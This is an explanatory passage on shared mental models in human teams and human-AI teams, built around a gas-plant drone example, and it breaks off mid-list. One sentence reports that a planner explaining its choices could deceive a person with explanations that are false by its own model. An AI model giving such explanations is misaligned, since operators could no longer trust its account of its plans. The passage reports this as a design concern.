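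Concept maps and card sorting can reveal this kind of difference. In a concept map, people link ideas or put actions in order, and in card sorting they arrange cards into groups. If the operator draws six links and the inspector draws five, and four of these are the same, there are seven different links in all and the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. The researcher usually chooses the concepts, so these methods miss beliefs about anything else. Researchers can instead ask people to write about the work in their own words and then code the text, but the result depends on how the coder reads it.

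Researchers can learn more about the structure of a mental model by asking people to rate how closely each pair of concepts is related. A program such as Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network, keeping a direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts connects them more closely. Rating every pair is tedious, because ten concepts make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, point out that such methods are least practical in disaster response, military and medical work, where shared models are thought to matter most.

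### Six measures and a worked example

Once researchers have each person's answers, they can score the team in several ways. In 2000, Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies teams, set out most of the measures in use.

Suppose the operator and the inspector each answer the same ten true-or-false questions, five about drones and five about steel. They agree on eight. They are both right on five of these, three about drones and two about steel, and both wrong on the other three. They disagree on the remaining two questions, where the operator is right about drones and the inspector is right about steel. Each has six right answers.

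| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Share of questions on which the two agree | 8 of 10, or 0.8 |
| Accuracy | Average share of right answers | 6 of 10 each, or 0.6 |
| Role-specific accuracy | Right answers on one's own subject | Operator 4 of 5, inspector 3 of 5, average 0.7 |
| Inter-positional accuracy | Right answers on the other person's subject | Operator 2 of 5, inspector 3 of 5, average 0.5 |
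| Knowledge distribution | Share of questions that at least one person got right | 7 of 10, or 0.7 |
| Perceived mutual understanding | How far the two believe they agree | 0.9, if both guess nine of ten |

The three questions they both got wrong are the most worrying, because comparing answers would reveal their two disagreements but give them no reason to discuss these three. If they settle both disagreements, their similarity rises to 1.0 whether or not they settle them correctly, while their accuracy ends up anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. A plant that measured only similarity would record the same improvement in every case.

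Similarity also depends on how much each person knows. Two people who learned separately and each get 90 per cent of the answers right will agree on about 82 per cent of them, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By the same formula, two people who each get 60 per cent right should agree on only 52 per cent. The operator and the inspector agree on 80 per cent, which suggests that their mistakes, as well as their knowledge, have a common source, such as the same out-of-date training course, though ten questions are too few to be sure.

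Researchers disagree about whether accuracy belongs in the definition of a shared mental model. Catholijn Jonker and colleagues leave it out, because one person's model can be checked against the facts without comparing it with a teammate's. For some purposes, similarity is enough. It doesn't matter which side people pass on in a corridor, as long as they all choose the same one. Other tasks also require accuracy. If a team agrees on too low an estimate of the charge a drone needs to get home, it could lose the drone.

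Measuring the accuracy of a mental model requires an answer key, which can be hard to write. Researchers often use an expert's answers because they can't work out the ideal ones. At the plant, where the detector changes every week, the expert's knowledge may be out of date too.

### Do teams with shared models perform better?

John Mathieu and colleagues tested the idea in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) by having 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulation on a personal computer. Each student rated how closely pairs of concepts were related, and a network program compared the two partners' ratings. Pairs with more similar models of either the task or the team then worked together better and performed better. Better teamwork statistically accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance, as the original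 idea would predict.

The effect may have been small. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list a study of 56 teams, probably this one, in which similarity had a correlation of 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Correlations that small could easily arise by chance with 56 teams, although these figures may be averages, and the correlations for one kind of model may have been stronger.

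Students in a simulation also have little at stake and no history together. Lim and Klein's 2006 study of 71 military combat teams is more convincing in this respect. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reports that similarity in the members' models of taskwork and teamwork predicted team performance, and that accurate taskwork models were also associated with better performance. Evidence on accuracy from other teams is less consistent. One study found a positive correlation with performance in a simulated search-and-capture task, while another found only a marginal effect.

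Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a better idea of the typical effect. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies of 3,738 teams. "Team cognition", which includes transactive memory as well as shared mental models, explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how well teams worked together and about 14 per cent of the variation in performance.

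Their meta-analysis of measurement, published the same year, included only the 23 studies that compared teammates' models with each other. They corrected the correlations for measurement error, so the values are somewhat larger than those in the original studies.

| How researchers elicited the models | Correlation of similarity with teamwork | Correlation of similarity with performance |
|---|---|---|
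| Ratings of pairs of concepts | 0.27 (6 samples) | 0.23 (9 samples) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3 samples) | 0.31 (6 samples) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5 samples) | 0.39 (6 samples) |
| All methods | 0.22 (17 samples) | 0.33 (19 samples) |

Teams whose members gave similar questionnaire answers performed better but didn't work together any better, which is odd because shared models are supposed to improve performance by helping people coordinate. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that what people know is enough to predict performance, but that predicting teamwork also requires knowing how they organise that knowledge. Similar answers may also partly reflect how knowledgeable the members are, since knowledgeable people would agree more often and do well at the task however they worked together.

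Results also vary widely around the average of −0.05. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that the true correlation could range from about −0.5 to 0.4 across settings, so a null result from a questionnaire at one plant may not be typical. They warn against drawing detailed conclusions about particular methods from so few studies.

Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, repeated the broader analysis with 128 studies of 4,943 teams. The correlation with performance was 0.35 overall and 0.39 for models that were similar or accurate. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 63 of every 100 teams in the top half for their models would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

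The update reversed one of the earlier results. In 2010, transactive memory (knowing who knows what) had the stronger link with performance, 0.44 against 0.32 for similar or accurate models. By 2017, its correlation had fallen to 0.29. Since the update includes the older studies, the newer ones must have found an even weaker link. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that modern teams are more specialised and spread out, and so depend more on a common view of the problem. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A ranking that can reverse in seven years isn't a good reason for a plant to neglect either kind of knowledge. Transactive memory still had the stronger link with teamwork, 0.44 against 0.32.

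The pooled figures are also less precise than they look. The performance analysis includes 7,775 teams, more than the whole database contains, so some teams must have been counted more than once.

Another meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler and colleagues, 2021), finds that team cognition matters most when a team has little help from other conditions, such as good leadership or technology. A clear console and a firm handover procedure might therefore partly protect the plant when the operator and the inspector understand each other poorly.

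These findings are mostly correlations, and the influence probably runs both ways. People who work together well learn what to expect of each other, which then helps them work together. Mathieu and colleagues measured the models before the performance, which helps establish the order of events but doesn't rule out that brighter or more motivated pairs learned the task faster and also flew better.

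### How teams build and lose a shared model

New teammates have different mental models because their training and experience differ. Their models can converge only if they interact, and some kinds of interaction seem to help more than others. Piet Van den Bossche and colleagues studied this in 2011 with teams in a business simulation. They distinguished three kinds of interaction: construction, in which someone explains her view; co-construction, in which teammates accept, reject or modify it; and constructive conflict, in which they argue over different interpretations until they resolve them. Constructive conflict was significantly correlated with the development of a shared model, but co-construction was not.

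This makes sense, because someone who accepts a statement without questioning it may have understood it differently from the person who made it. If the operator objects that the detector missed the rust on upper 14 last week, the inspector has to explain that the detector is now meant to ignore light rust. The study shows only a correlation, though. An argument will help only if it stays on the subject and at least one person has the relevant facts.

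A team can't easily start constructive conflict over a mistake that everyone shares, such as the three questions both members of the pair got wrong. Someone outside the pair has to challenge those answers, or a test on the real equipment has to show that they are wrong.

Some studies suggest that shared displays also help team members' mental models converge, because everyone can point to the same picture. The quality of this evidence varies. In one study by Bolstad and Endsley, teams with shared displays performed better, but the researchers treated the display as a sign of a shared model and never measured what team members believed.

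Good mental models make it easier to learn new facts because people can relate them to what they already know, but wrong models can be hard to correct. For example, an operator who learned that "hold" always ends with a return to the inspection may treat the first exception as a glitch and keep the rule.

Teams also tend to learn each other's jobs over time. Cooke and her colleagues found this in groups ranging from avionics troubleshooters to undergraduates. Members became less specialised and their inter-positional accuracy, or knowledge of each other's roles, rose. Teams in which it rose performed better. Cross-training, in which people practise a teammate's role, aims to speed this up. A morning on the inspector's rounds might teach the operator why he deletes some marks, which she could not learn from the console.

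A shared model needs maintenance because people forget, especially the parts they seldom use. Regular training together helps keep teamwork knowledge fresh, and briefings before or after a task do the same for taskwork knowledge. People also leave. A new inspector may know as much about steel as the old one but not know that the operator phones only about cracks, so he may assume that no call means she has found nothing.

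The facts can also change. If both people see a change, they can update their models without talking. But the operator can't see the inspectors delete rust marks, so someone has to tell her. In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intention, teammates commit both to reaching the goal and to informing each other of important events. An inspector who wants the plant to be safe must therefore also see it as his job to tell the operator what he deleted.

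### Is team cognition in the knowledge or in the interaction?

Cooke came to doubt that researchers could understand a team by measuring its members one at a time. In a theory she and her colleagues call interactive team cognition, a team's thinking is something its members do together in a particular situation, and researchers should study it at the level of the team. On this view, an expert crew's skill consists of asking the right person, passing on information in time and noticing when a colleague has gone quiet, so researchers would not find it by measuring how much the members' answers overlap.

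The operator and the inspector would therefore answer the ten questions as a pair, or draw one concept map together. Their personalities, habits of speech and willingness to defer would then affect the result, as they do at work. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* notes that Cooke called for such methods in 2004, and that researchers had made little use of them 18 years later.

Suppose the pair keep every answer they already agree on and discuss only the other two. They will get five right if the person with the wrong answer wins both arguments, and seven if the person with the right answer does. Their separate scores can't predict which will happen, so Cooke has a point about interaction. But what they already know still limits the result, because discussion can't raise the score above seven unless it makes them question something they both believe.

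Defenders of shared mental models can also reply that interaction doesn't explain the original observation that expert teams can coordinate without talking. Their members must already know something that lets them do this. Cooke could answer that people also interact by watching and responding to each other, and that they acquired the knowledge by working together.

The statistics give the defenders some support. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found that teamwork quality and cohesion (how attached members feel to the team) together explained about 12 per cent of the variation in performance. Adding team cognition raised this to about 17 per cent. If knowledge were only a by-product of interaction, it should have added little after they accounted for teamwork. However, they combined correlations from several sets of studies to get this result, and ratings of "teamwork" may well miss the small,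 well-timed exchanges that Cooke has in mind.

The two views lead to different checks, and the plant could use both. Separate questionnaires would show who is wrong about the detector, including where everyone is wrong in the same way. The plant could also give the pair a misleading "no mark" during a practice shift and watch whether the right person speaks up. Including the drones' software in either check would be harder, because researchers have not agreed on what sharing a mental model with a machine would mean.

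## Shared mental models between people and machines

Suppose the plant asks the operator its ten questions and has an engineer look for the answers in the drones' flight software. The engineer can find some of them, such as the charge at which a drone must fly home, and compare them with the operator's. But no file records what the inspector thinks of light surface rust, even though a month of his deletions has changed what the detector marks.

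### What a machine can hold

Around 2010, Catholijn Jonker, Birna van Riemsdijk and Bas Vermeulen proposed a definition of a shared mental model that can include a machine. The researcher chooses a set of questions, then counts how many both parties can answer and how many of those answers agree. The machine needs a way of producing answers, but the definition doesn't require it to have beliefs.

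Suppose the operator answers all ten questions, while the flight software answers six and matches her answers on five. Both can then answer 60 per cent of the questions, and their answers match on 50 per cent. Where their answers differ, either the operator or the software needs correcting. The four questions the software can't answer require new software, or a decision that the machine doesn't need to represent those things.

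The result depends on who chose the questions, as it does with people. Machines add the problem that a stored answer may not control what they do, as when two parts of the software keep different copies of the battery threshold. A learned detector stores no statement about rust, so the plant can get its "answer" only by showing it pictures. A language model will answer nearly any question about itself, but the plant still has to check the answer against the model's behaviour.

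In 2017, Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams set out what a machine should represent if it is to work in a team. Their framework covers the team's goals, each member's role and abilities, and what each member believes, and the machine has to keep all of this current. On the drone console, such a record might show that the operator is responsible for approving close passes and is busy with another drone. Deciding when to update the record of her beliefs is hard. If the software records that she knows about a new mark as soon as it appears on her screen, it will often be wrong. Waiting until she opens the picture would be safer, but even then she may not have taken it in.

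Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, distinguish the models that each party has of the task, of itself and of the other party. In the drone example, these models might include the following.

| | The task | Itself | The other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Someone must check upper 14 before the storm | She can steer one drone at a time | A drone flies home when its charge is low |
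| Flight software | Photograph upper 14 by four o'clock | A drone can fly for 25 minutes in this wind | The operator takes about ten seconds to approve a route |

The scheme also includes the task as it really is, which neither party knows, so a shared model could mean several things. For example, the operator's view of the drone may match the software's record of its abilities while both are wrong about the flange. The bottom right-hand cell is especially easy to get wrong. Zahedi and colleagues report that every system in their survey that tries to correct a person's view of the task assumes its model of that person is accurate.

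### The smallest correction that makes a plan make sense

When a drone's plan differs from what the operator expects, the software can change the plan to suit her or correct her expectation. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) worked out a method for correcting the expectation. They assume that a plan makes sense to someone if it is the best plan according to her own model, so an explanation should change the operator's model just enough that the drone's plan becomes the best one.

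Suppose a drone has to reach upper 14. The direct route takes three minutes, the route over the top deck four, and the route round the north side five. The drone sets off round the north side, which puzzles the operator because her model lacks three facts that the software's includes. A working crane blocks the direct route, the wind over the top deck is above the drone's limit, and the battery threshold has risen from 30 to 38 per cent.

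| What the console tells her | Best route in her corrected model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Direct, 3 minutes |
| The crane | Over the top deck, 4 minutes |
| The wind | Direct, 3 minutes |
| The battery threshold | Direct, 3 minutes |
| The crane and the wind | North side, 5 minutes |

The corrections about the crane and the wind together make the drone's route the best one, but no single correction is enough. The battery threshold doesn't affect the choice, so the console can leave it out.

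Let *C*(*p*, *M*) be the cost of plan *p* according to model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The machine's plan has the lowest cost in its own model *R*, so *C*(*p*, *R*) = *C*\*(*R*). In the human's model *H*, another plan has a lower cost, so *C*(*p*, *H*) > *C*\*(*H*). The program looks for the smallest set of changes that turns *H* into a new model *N* in which *C*(*p*, *N*) = *C*\*(*N*). Every change must bring *H* closer to *R*. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the machine could deceive the person with explanations that are false according to its own model.

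They tested the method by computation alone, randomly deleting parts of the "human" model in standard planning problems. In two of the three kinds of problem, the models had ten differences, and one to three corrections were enough. The third kind had five differences, and the program needed to correct four or all five, so a short explanation doesn't always exist. The search also slows down as the number of differences grows. On one problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

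A smallest correction deliberately leaves other mistakes in place. After the explanation about the crane and the wind, the operator still believes in the old battery threshold, so the next drone that turns back at 34 per cent will surprise her. Chakraborti and colleagues show that a leftover mistake can undo the original explanation. Their example is a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, where tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows neither requirement wonders why it tucks its arm. The smallest correction is "moving requires a tucked arm". If she later learns that moving also requires crouching, she will expect a separate crouch and the plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation, that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm produces it, stays valid whatever else she learns about the differences between the models. It seems the better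 choice for an operator who will work with the same machine for months.

The larger weakness is that the machine must already know the person's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that help with everyday tasks, since people don't want to spell out everything they believe. Its system uses a language model to predict, from the person's question, where the person's model differs from the robot's. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes another approach, which looks for an explanation that works for several possible human models at once. It also notes that no general procedure can find the best plan for every system that mixes continuous quantities, such as battery charge, with discrete choices. A real drone may therefore have to use a good enough plan instead of the best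 one.

Studies with people are encouraging but limited. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* reports that in studies using plans drawn on maps, people understood such explanations and thought them necessary. But according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several explanations can tie for smallest, and people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

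The method also assumes that the human's model is the one that needs correcting. If the crane stopped work an hour ago and the software's model was not updated, the explanation will lead the operator to give up a true belief. She needs to be able to reply "the crane has finished" and have the software correct its own model. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes such two-way reconciliation, which starts when the person interrupts or when the robot detects that she has done something its model of her did not predict. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether both models become more accurate, but reports no results.

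### Inferring a mismatch from what people do

A program can also try to infer what someone believes from her actions. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) does this for simulated heart surgery. The patient receives heparin during the operation to stop the blood from clotting, and protamine afterwards to reverse its effect. The team gives heparin all at once, but must give protamine in small amounts over five to ten minutes because some patients react to it dangerously. A trainee anaesthetist could easily assume that both drugs are given the same way, and the surgeon may not see the mistake because a sterile drape hangs between them.

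The program starts with a probability for each belief the trainee might hold, then multiplies it by the probability of each of the trainee's actions under that belief. In the simulation, a trainee who understands the procedure is more likely to talk to the surgeon beforehand. In an invented example, such a trainee speaks up in 40 per cent of steps, and one with the wrong idea in 20 per cent. Two silent steps then have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 under the right belief and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under the wrong one. If both beliefs were equally likely at the start, the chance that the trainee has the wrong idea rises from 50 to 64 per cent. The program does the same for every team member and reports a mismatch if their most probable beliefs differ.

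Seo and colleagues simulated 300 operations, including 155 in which the trainee was mistaken. When the surgeon asked for protamine, before any harm had occurred, the program had identified 119 of the 155, or 76.8 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 66.3 per cent. These figures imply that it also raised a false alarm in about 65 of the 145 operations in which the trainee was not mistaken.

The paper argues that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. But a surgical team that hears a false alarm in nearly half of its normal operations will probably start to ignore the alarms. Also, presumably far fewer than half of trainees are mistaken. If one in a hundred were mistaken and the program's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 60 would be correct. A program adjusted for this lower rate would raise fewer alarms but miss more mistakes.

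In a second simulated task, a nurse fetched a tool from outside the sterile area and might have misunderstood which one the team wanted. The program detected 75.9 per cent of mismatches within five steps of the request and 98.5 per cent after the whole sequence, by which time the nurse would already have brought the wrong tool. No people took part in either test. The program also had the exact rules that generated the simulated behaviour, which it would not have for a real nurse or drone operator.

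A later system from the same laboratory learns the rules from people. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to do two computer tasks with a robot partner and to mark where they intended to go next. In one task the pair carried boxes too heavy for either alone, and in the other they rescued flood victims from three sites. Each partner could see only part of the scene, and they could not communicate. The program used these records to learn to infer a person's intention from their movements.

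It then coached new pairs. It continually estimated the score the pair would get with their current intentions and the score they would get if both followed the best joint plan. If the difference was large enough to justify an interruption, it paused the task and recommended a move. In a randomised trial with 60 people, half of whom had the coach, coached pairs averaged 90.8 points in the box task, against 78.6 for uncoached pairs, and rescued 6.1 of seven victims, against 5.3. The coach interrupted about four times on average in the box task and twice in the rescue task.

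This is good evidence that the coach helped, but weaker evidence that it did so by aligning anyone's mental model. The coach could see the whole scene, while its users saw only part of it, and it told them what to do. Users who followed its advice would score higher even if their mental models stayed the same. Seo and colleagues measured scores and users' opinions of the coach, but not whether users predicted their partner better afterwards. A fairer test would give a third group the same advice at random moments, or withdraw the coach and see whether the benefit lasted.

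### Finding a mismatch in what people say

When teammates talk, their words give more direct evidence of their mental models. For *Are you with me?* (2026), Kowalyshyn and Scheutz recorded 20 pairs of people searching a video-game landscape. One partner had binoculars but no descriptions of the targets, and the other had written descriptions but could not see far. The researchers used a language model to track what each partner seemed to believe after each remark and to look for four kinds of discrepancy.

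| Discrepancy | Meaning | At the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One believes something and the other believes its negation | The operator thinks the drone is at upper 14, and the inspector thinks it is not |
| Omission | One lacks a belief that the other holds | The inspector knows that the detector ignores light rust, and the operator doesn't |
| False belief | The facts contradict it | Both think the crane has stopped |
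| Unsupported belief | Nothing available confirms or contradicts it | The operator thinks a shadow looks like a crack |

Over four rounds of eight minutes, the pairs produced 1,447 discrepancies, or more than two a minute. Omissions were by far the most common type, and some were probably harmless, so a system that warned of every omission would be a nuisance. A system at the plant would need to identify the omissions that affect a decision.

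The number of discrepancies in a pair's first three rounds predicted the number in the fourth, with a correlation of 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that this may only mean that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others. Their evidence that discrepancies harm performance comes from two pairs. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 points out of 19 and the other scored 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

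The pairs were all human. If one partner were a drone, the same method could read the software's stored state directly and would only have to infer the operator's beliefs from her spoken orders. But an operator who gives short commands reveals much less of what she thinks than someone chatting with a colleague, and the method can't detect a belief that she never mentions or acts on.

### What experiments with mixed teams have measured

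The idea of training people and robots together predates these detection methods. In 2013, Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah borrowed cross-training from human teams. In their experiment with 36 people, a person placed screws and a robot drilled them. People in the cross-training group swapped roles with the robot during practice, so that the robot could learn each person's preferred order of work by watching. The comparison group taught the robot by rewarding good actions. When the pairs then did the job, the cross-trained pairs spent 71 per cent more time moving at the same time, and the person spent 41 per cent less time waiting.

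Nikolaidis and Shah's study is one of the few that measured both the person's mental model and the robot's. They encoded the robot's knowledge of the roles in a form they could compare with the person's. This was possible because the task allowed only a few orders for placing and drilling the screws. An operator's knowledge of a fleet of drones can't be encoded as compactly.

Nader Hanna and Deborah Richards (2018) studied students who worked with an animated character in a virtual world. Students who reported more shared understanding with the character also tended to report more trust in it. But both measures were self-reported, and people can feel understood by a machine that has no model of them.

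Felix Gervits and colleagues (2020) had people work with robots in a simulated space station and found that teams did better when the robots had a common model of the task and of each other's activities. This is a reason to connect the drones' records to each other, because an operator shouldn't have to tell one drone what another has already found. But the study varied what the robots shared with each other and did not measure how closely the person's model matched theirs.

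Beau Schelble and colleagues (2022) used measures closer to those used in human teams. They compared teams of three people with teams in which software agents took one or two of the three places, all working on a simulated emergency response. Similarity between teammates' models was less consistent in the mixed teams than in the all-human ones, and people felt they shared less understanding with agents than with other people. Stating goals explicitly and sending messages about actions helped the mixed teams develop a common view. This fits the advice to have a drone console display its current goal, even when the operator set it herself.

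*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting to know a machine. Sixty people each flew a simulated aircraft alongside a second one controlled by software. Together they had to identify targets and find out which carried weapons. One group read a six-page "model card" about the software's rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another practised with the software for a round, and a control group learned only the commands. After four rounds, everyone answered three questions about what the software would do in a given situation.

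| Group | Average score per round | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Quiz, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Control | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

The scores were nearly the same, and the differences in the quiz were not statistically significant. Each question appears to have had two possible answers. If so, someone who guessed throughout would average 1.5, the same as the control group's average after 16 minutes of working with the software.

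Both trained groups sent the software's aircraft to identify weapons more often than the control group did, which made sense because that aircraft could withstand more damage. The control group gradually discovered the same tactic. People who had read the card adopted it fastest, but then tended to stick to it and avoid any risk to themselves. This protected them from very low scores but kept many of them from high ones. Some needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the software make its own decisions, but reported more effort and frustration.

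Bowers and colleagues sensibly recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test the combination. The software also followed fixed rules throughout, so the experiment can't show which kind of training remains most effective when a system changes. If a detector has changed since last month and the operator trusts a six-page card describing the old version, that card could do more harm than having no card.

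Another proposal is to let people question the machine after the job. Military teams and hospital staff already hold after-action reviews to go over what happened and why. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that replays, side by side, the human's and the AI's views of a joint building task in Minecraft. A language model uses the AI's log and a description of its rules to answer questions such as why the AI kept chopping wood when there was already enough.

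The paper proposes a user study but reports no results. People would work with the AI three times, with or without using the tool in between, and the researchers could plant faults in the AI's perception, decisions or actions to see whether people could identify them. Finding these faults would be a more demanding test than asking people whether they feel they understand the AI. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier systems in which a language model explained a robot's log clearly but not always correctly, so the tool could give people false beliefs.

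In 2022, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* concluded that the field still lacked effective ways to measure a model shared between people and AI. Without such a measure, nobody could show that more sharing leads to better performance, as researchers have done for human teams. The later experiments don't show this either. Seo and colleagues improved performance but didn't measure a shared model. Bowers and colleagues measured people's understanding of the software and found no clear difference in understanding or scores. A convincing study would need to measure both sides' answers before the task, in enough teams to see whether agreement predicts the result, and preferably check whether the answers are accurate.

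### Mistakes that a person can predict

An operator may not need to share much with a detector if she knows when it goes wrong, and a less accurate detector with predictable errors can be more useful to her than a more accurate one. Suppose one detector misclassifies ten of 100 pictures of flanges, and these are exactly the ten that show wet steel. Another misclassifies only five of 100, but the five have nothing visible in common. With the first detector, the operator can send an inspector to the ten wet flanges and end up with no mistakes. If she sends him to any ten flanges with the second, she should expect between four and five mistakes to remain.

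Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They tested which boundaries people can learn by varying the rule that determined when the AI was wrong. Online workers inspected objects on an imaginary production line and decided for each one whether to accept an AI's recommendation. They lost much more for accepting a wrong recommendation than they earned for accepting a right one.

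People did better when one or two features of an object were enough to predict the AI's mistakes. They also did better when the AI was always wrong in those cases than when it was only sometimes wrong. Having more features to keep track of made the task harder, because the worker had to find out which ones mattered. The experiment measured how well people chose between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice, and the researchers inferred from those choices how much of the boundary people had learned.

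The drone example shows why randomness is a problem. If the first detector still makes ten mistakes, but they now fall randomly on half of 20 wet pictures, the operator has to send the inspector to 20 flanges instead of ten, and half of his visits will be wasted. She will also learn the pattern more slowly, since a correct result on wet steel looks like evidence against it.

The aircraft software in Bowers and colleagues' experiment used a difficult rule. It favoured one quarter of the map only if that quarter held at least seven more unknown targets than the next. When asked what the software would do with a lead of six, fewer than half of each group answered correctly. Most people who discussed the formulas afterwards thought them too complex to use during the game. A designer could have chosen a simpler but somewhat less efficient rule.

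The designer has less choice with a trained detector. Its mistakes may follow no rule that can be stated in a sentence, or a rule that depends on features people can't see. The plant can still look for simple conditions, such as wet steel or low sun, that account for many of the mistakes, and have the detector return "no reading" in those cases. The detector would then give fewer answers, but the operator would have less to remember. She can learn where the detector fails only if she finds out when it was wrong, and the inspectors' corrections don't currently reach her. Retraining may also change where it fails, so an update has to be compatible with what operators already know.

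### Teammate or tool

Talk of sharing a mental model with a machine suggests that the machine is a teammate, a view that Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass disputed in 2007. People in a good team share goals and mental models, put the team's needs before their own, and trust each other to do their part. Groom and Nass argued that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that this requires. A robot has no interests of its own to set aside, so its obedience is not a sign of loyalty. They thought designers should let robots complement people rather than try to make them substitutes for human teammates.

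The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake to design machines as teammates. He prefers to speak of powerful tools, appliances and control centres, with people responsible for what the machines do. In his view, a machine can be highly automated and still leave people with a high level of control. A digital camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. He thinks designers who try to build a teammate may hide the controls and leave it unclear who is to blame for an accident.

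The National Academies' report on human-AI teams answers part of this objection. It treats the AI as a member of a team but says the human should remain in charge, for both ethical and practical reasons. Members of a team needn't be equals, since surgeons and ship's captains have authority over the rest of their teams. Coactive design suggests another reply, because it concerns only how the parties depend on each other, and a party can do its part without understanding what a team is, as a guide dog does.

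The dispute matters for control when something goes wrong and nobody has given an order. Suppose the wind is rising towards the drones' limit. On the team view, the software should warn the operator early, take account of how busy she is, and perhaps offer to bring some drones home. On the tool view, the console should show the wind and the limit clearly, the operator should set the alert threshold, and a named person should be responsible for that setting. The two designs could look almost identical on the screen, but they differ in whom the plant expects to notice the problem if no warning comes.

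The teammate and tool views also differ in how much a machine may do on its own authority. If a teammate detects that the operator is exhausted, it seems natural for it to take over some of her work, as Lyons suggested. An operator who thinks of the software as a tool will ask who authorised this, how she can reverse it, and what happens if the software's estimate of her condition is wrong. These are good questions under either view, but the team metaphor makes them easier to forget.

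Calling an adaptive system a "teammate" is risky because the operator may expect it to tell her when it changes. A human colleague who had changed his mind about surface rust might mention it, and the operator would be right to feel let down if he didn't. A retrained detector gives no such warning unless someone has built one. The requirements that researchers have drawn from human teams are still a useful checklist for drone designers. In the operator's training, though, it is probably safer to call the drones machines and to name the person who has to tell her when they change.

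## Words for machine concepts that people lack

The plant's engineers may want to warn the operator about a group of pictures that the detector treats differently than a person would, but have no word for the group. Suppose the detector keeps marking flanges that every inspector thinks are sound. Some of the pictures show stains and others show glare, so neither word covers the whole group. If the engineers call the group "early corrosion", the operator will assume that the steel is starting to rust, which nobody has checked.

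Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that a learned system may have concepts that people lack, because people and machines sort the world differently. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. It may have recognised a pattern that people had never noticed, though nobody has established what the pattern was. Hewitt and colleagues propose new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

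### Neither too exact nor too vague

A useful word leaves out most of the detail, but not all of it. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around a table, because they would hardly ever use it. "Thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues want terms between these extremes. Engineers can already read every number in a neural network without understanding what the network does. Saying that a chess program will give up pieces for a better position is easy to understand, but too vague to predict its next move.

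They also think new words reduce confirmation bias, here people's tendency to find human concepts in machines because they are looking for them. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single value inside a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the model has the human concept. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the model's concept probably differs from the human one in ways they have yet to discover.

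Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that people can describe anything with enough existing words, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy. Someone without the word "house" would have to explain the idea every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". New words therefore mainly save effort, which makes the title of their paper too strong. Saving effort still matters to an operator who has ten seconds to read a message.

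Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts without any help. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines outperform people. The demonstrations in their paper don't test either prediction.

Engineers may need words for machine concepts well before operators do. At the plant, the engineers could call the puzzling pictures "K marks" and have the inspectors record how many of the flanges in them rust within a year. Until they have the results, "K mark" is a poor word for the operator's console because it doesn't tell her what to do.

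### Training a single word

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a word to this system in four steps:

1. They add a token that appears in no ordinary text, and give it a starting embedding, which can be random or copied from an existing word.
2. They put the token into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer".
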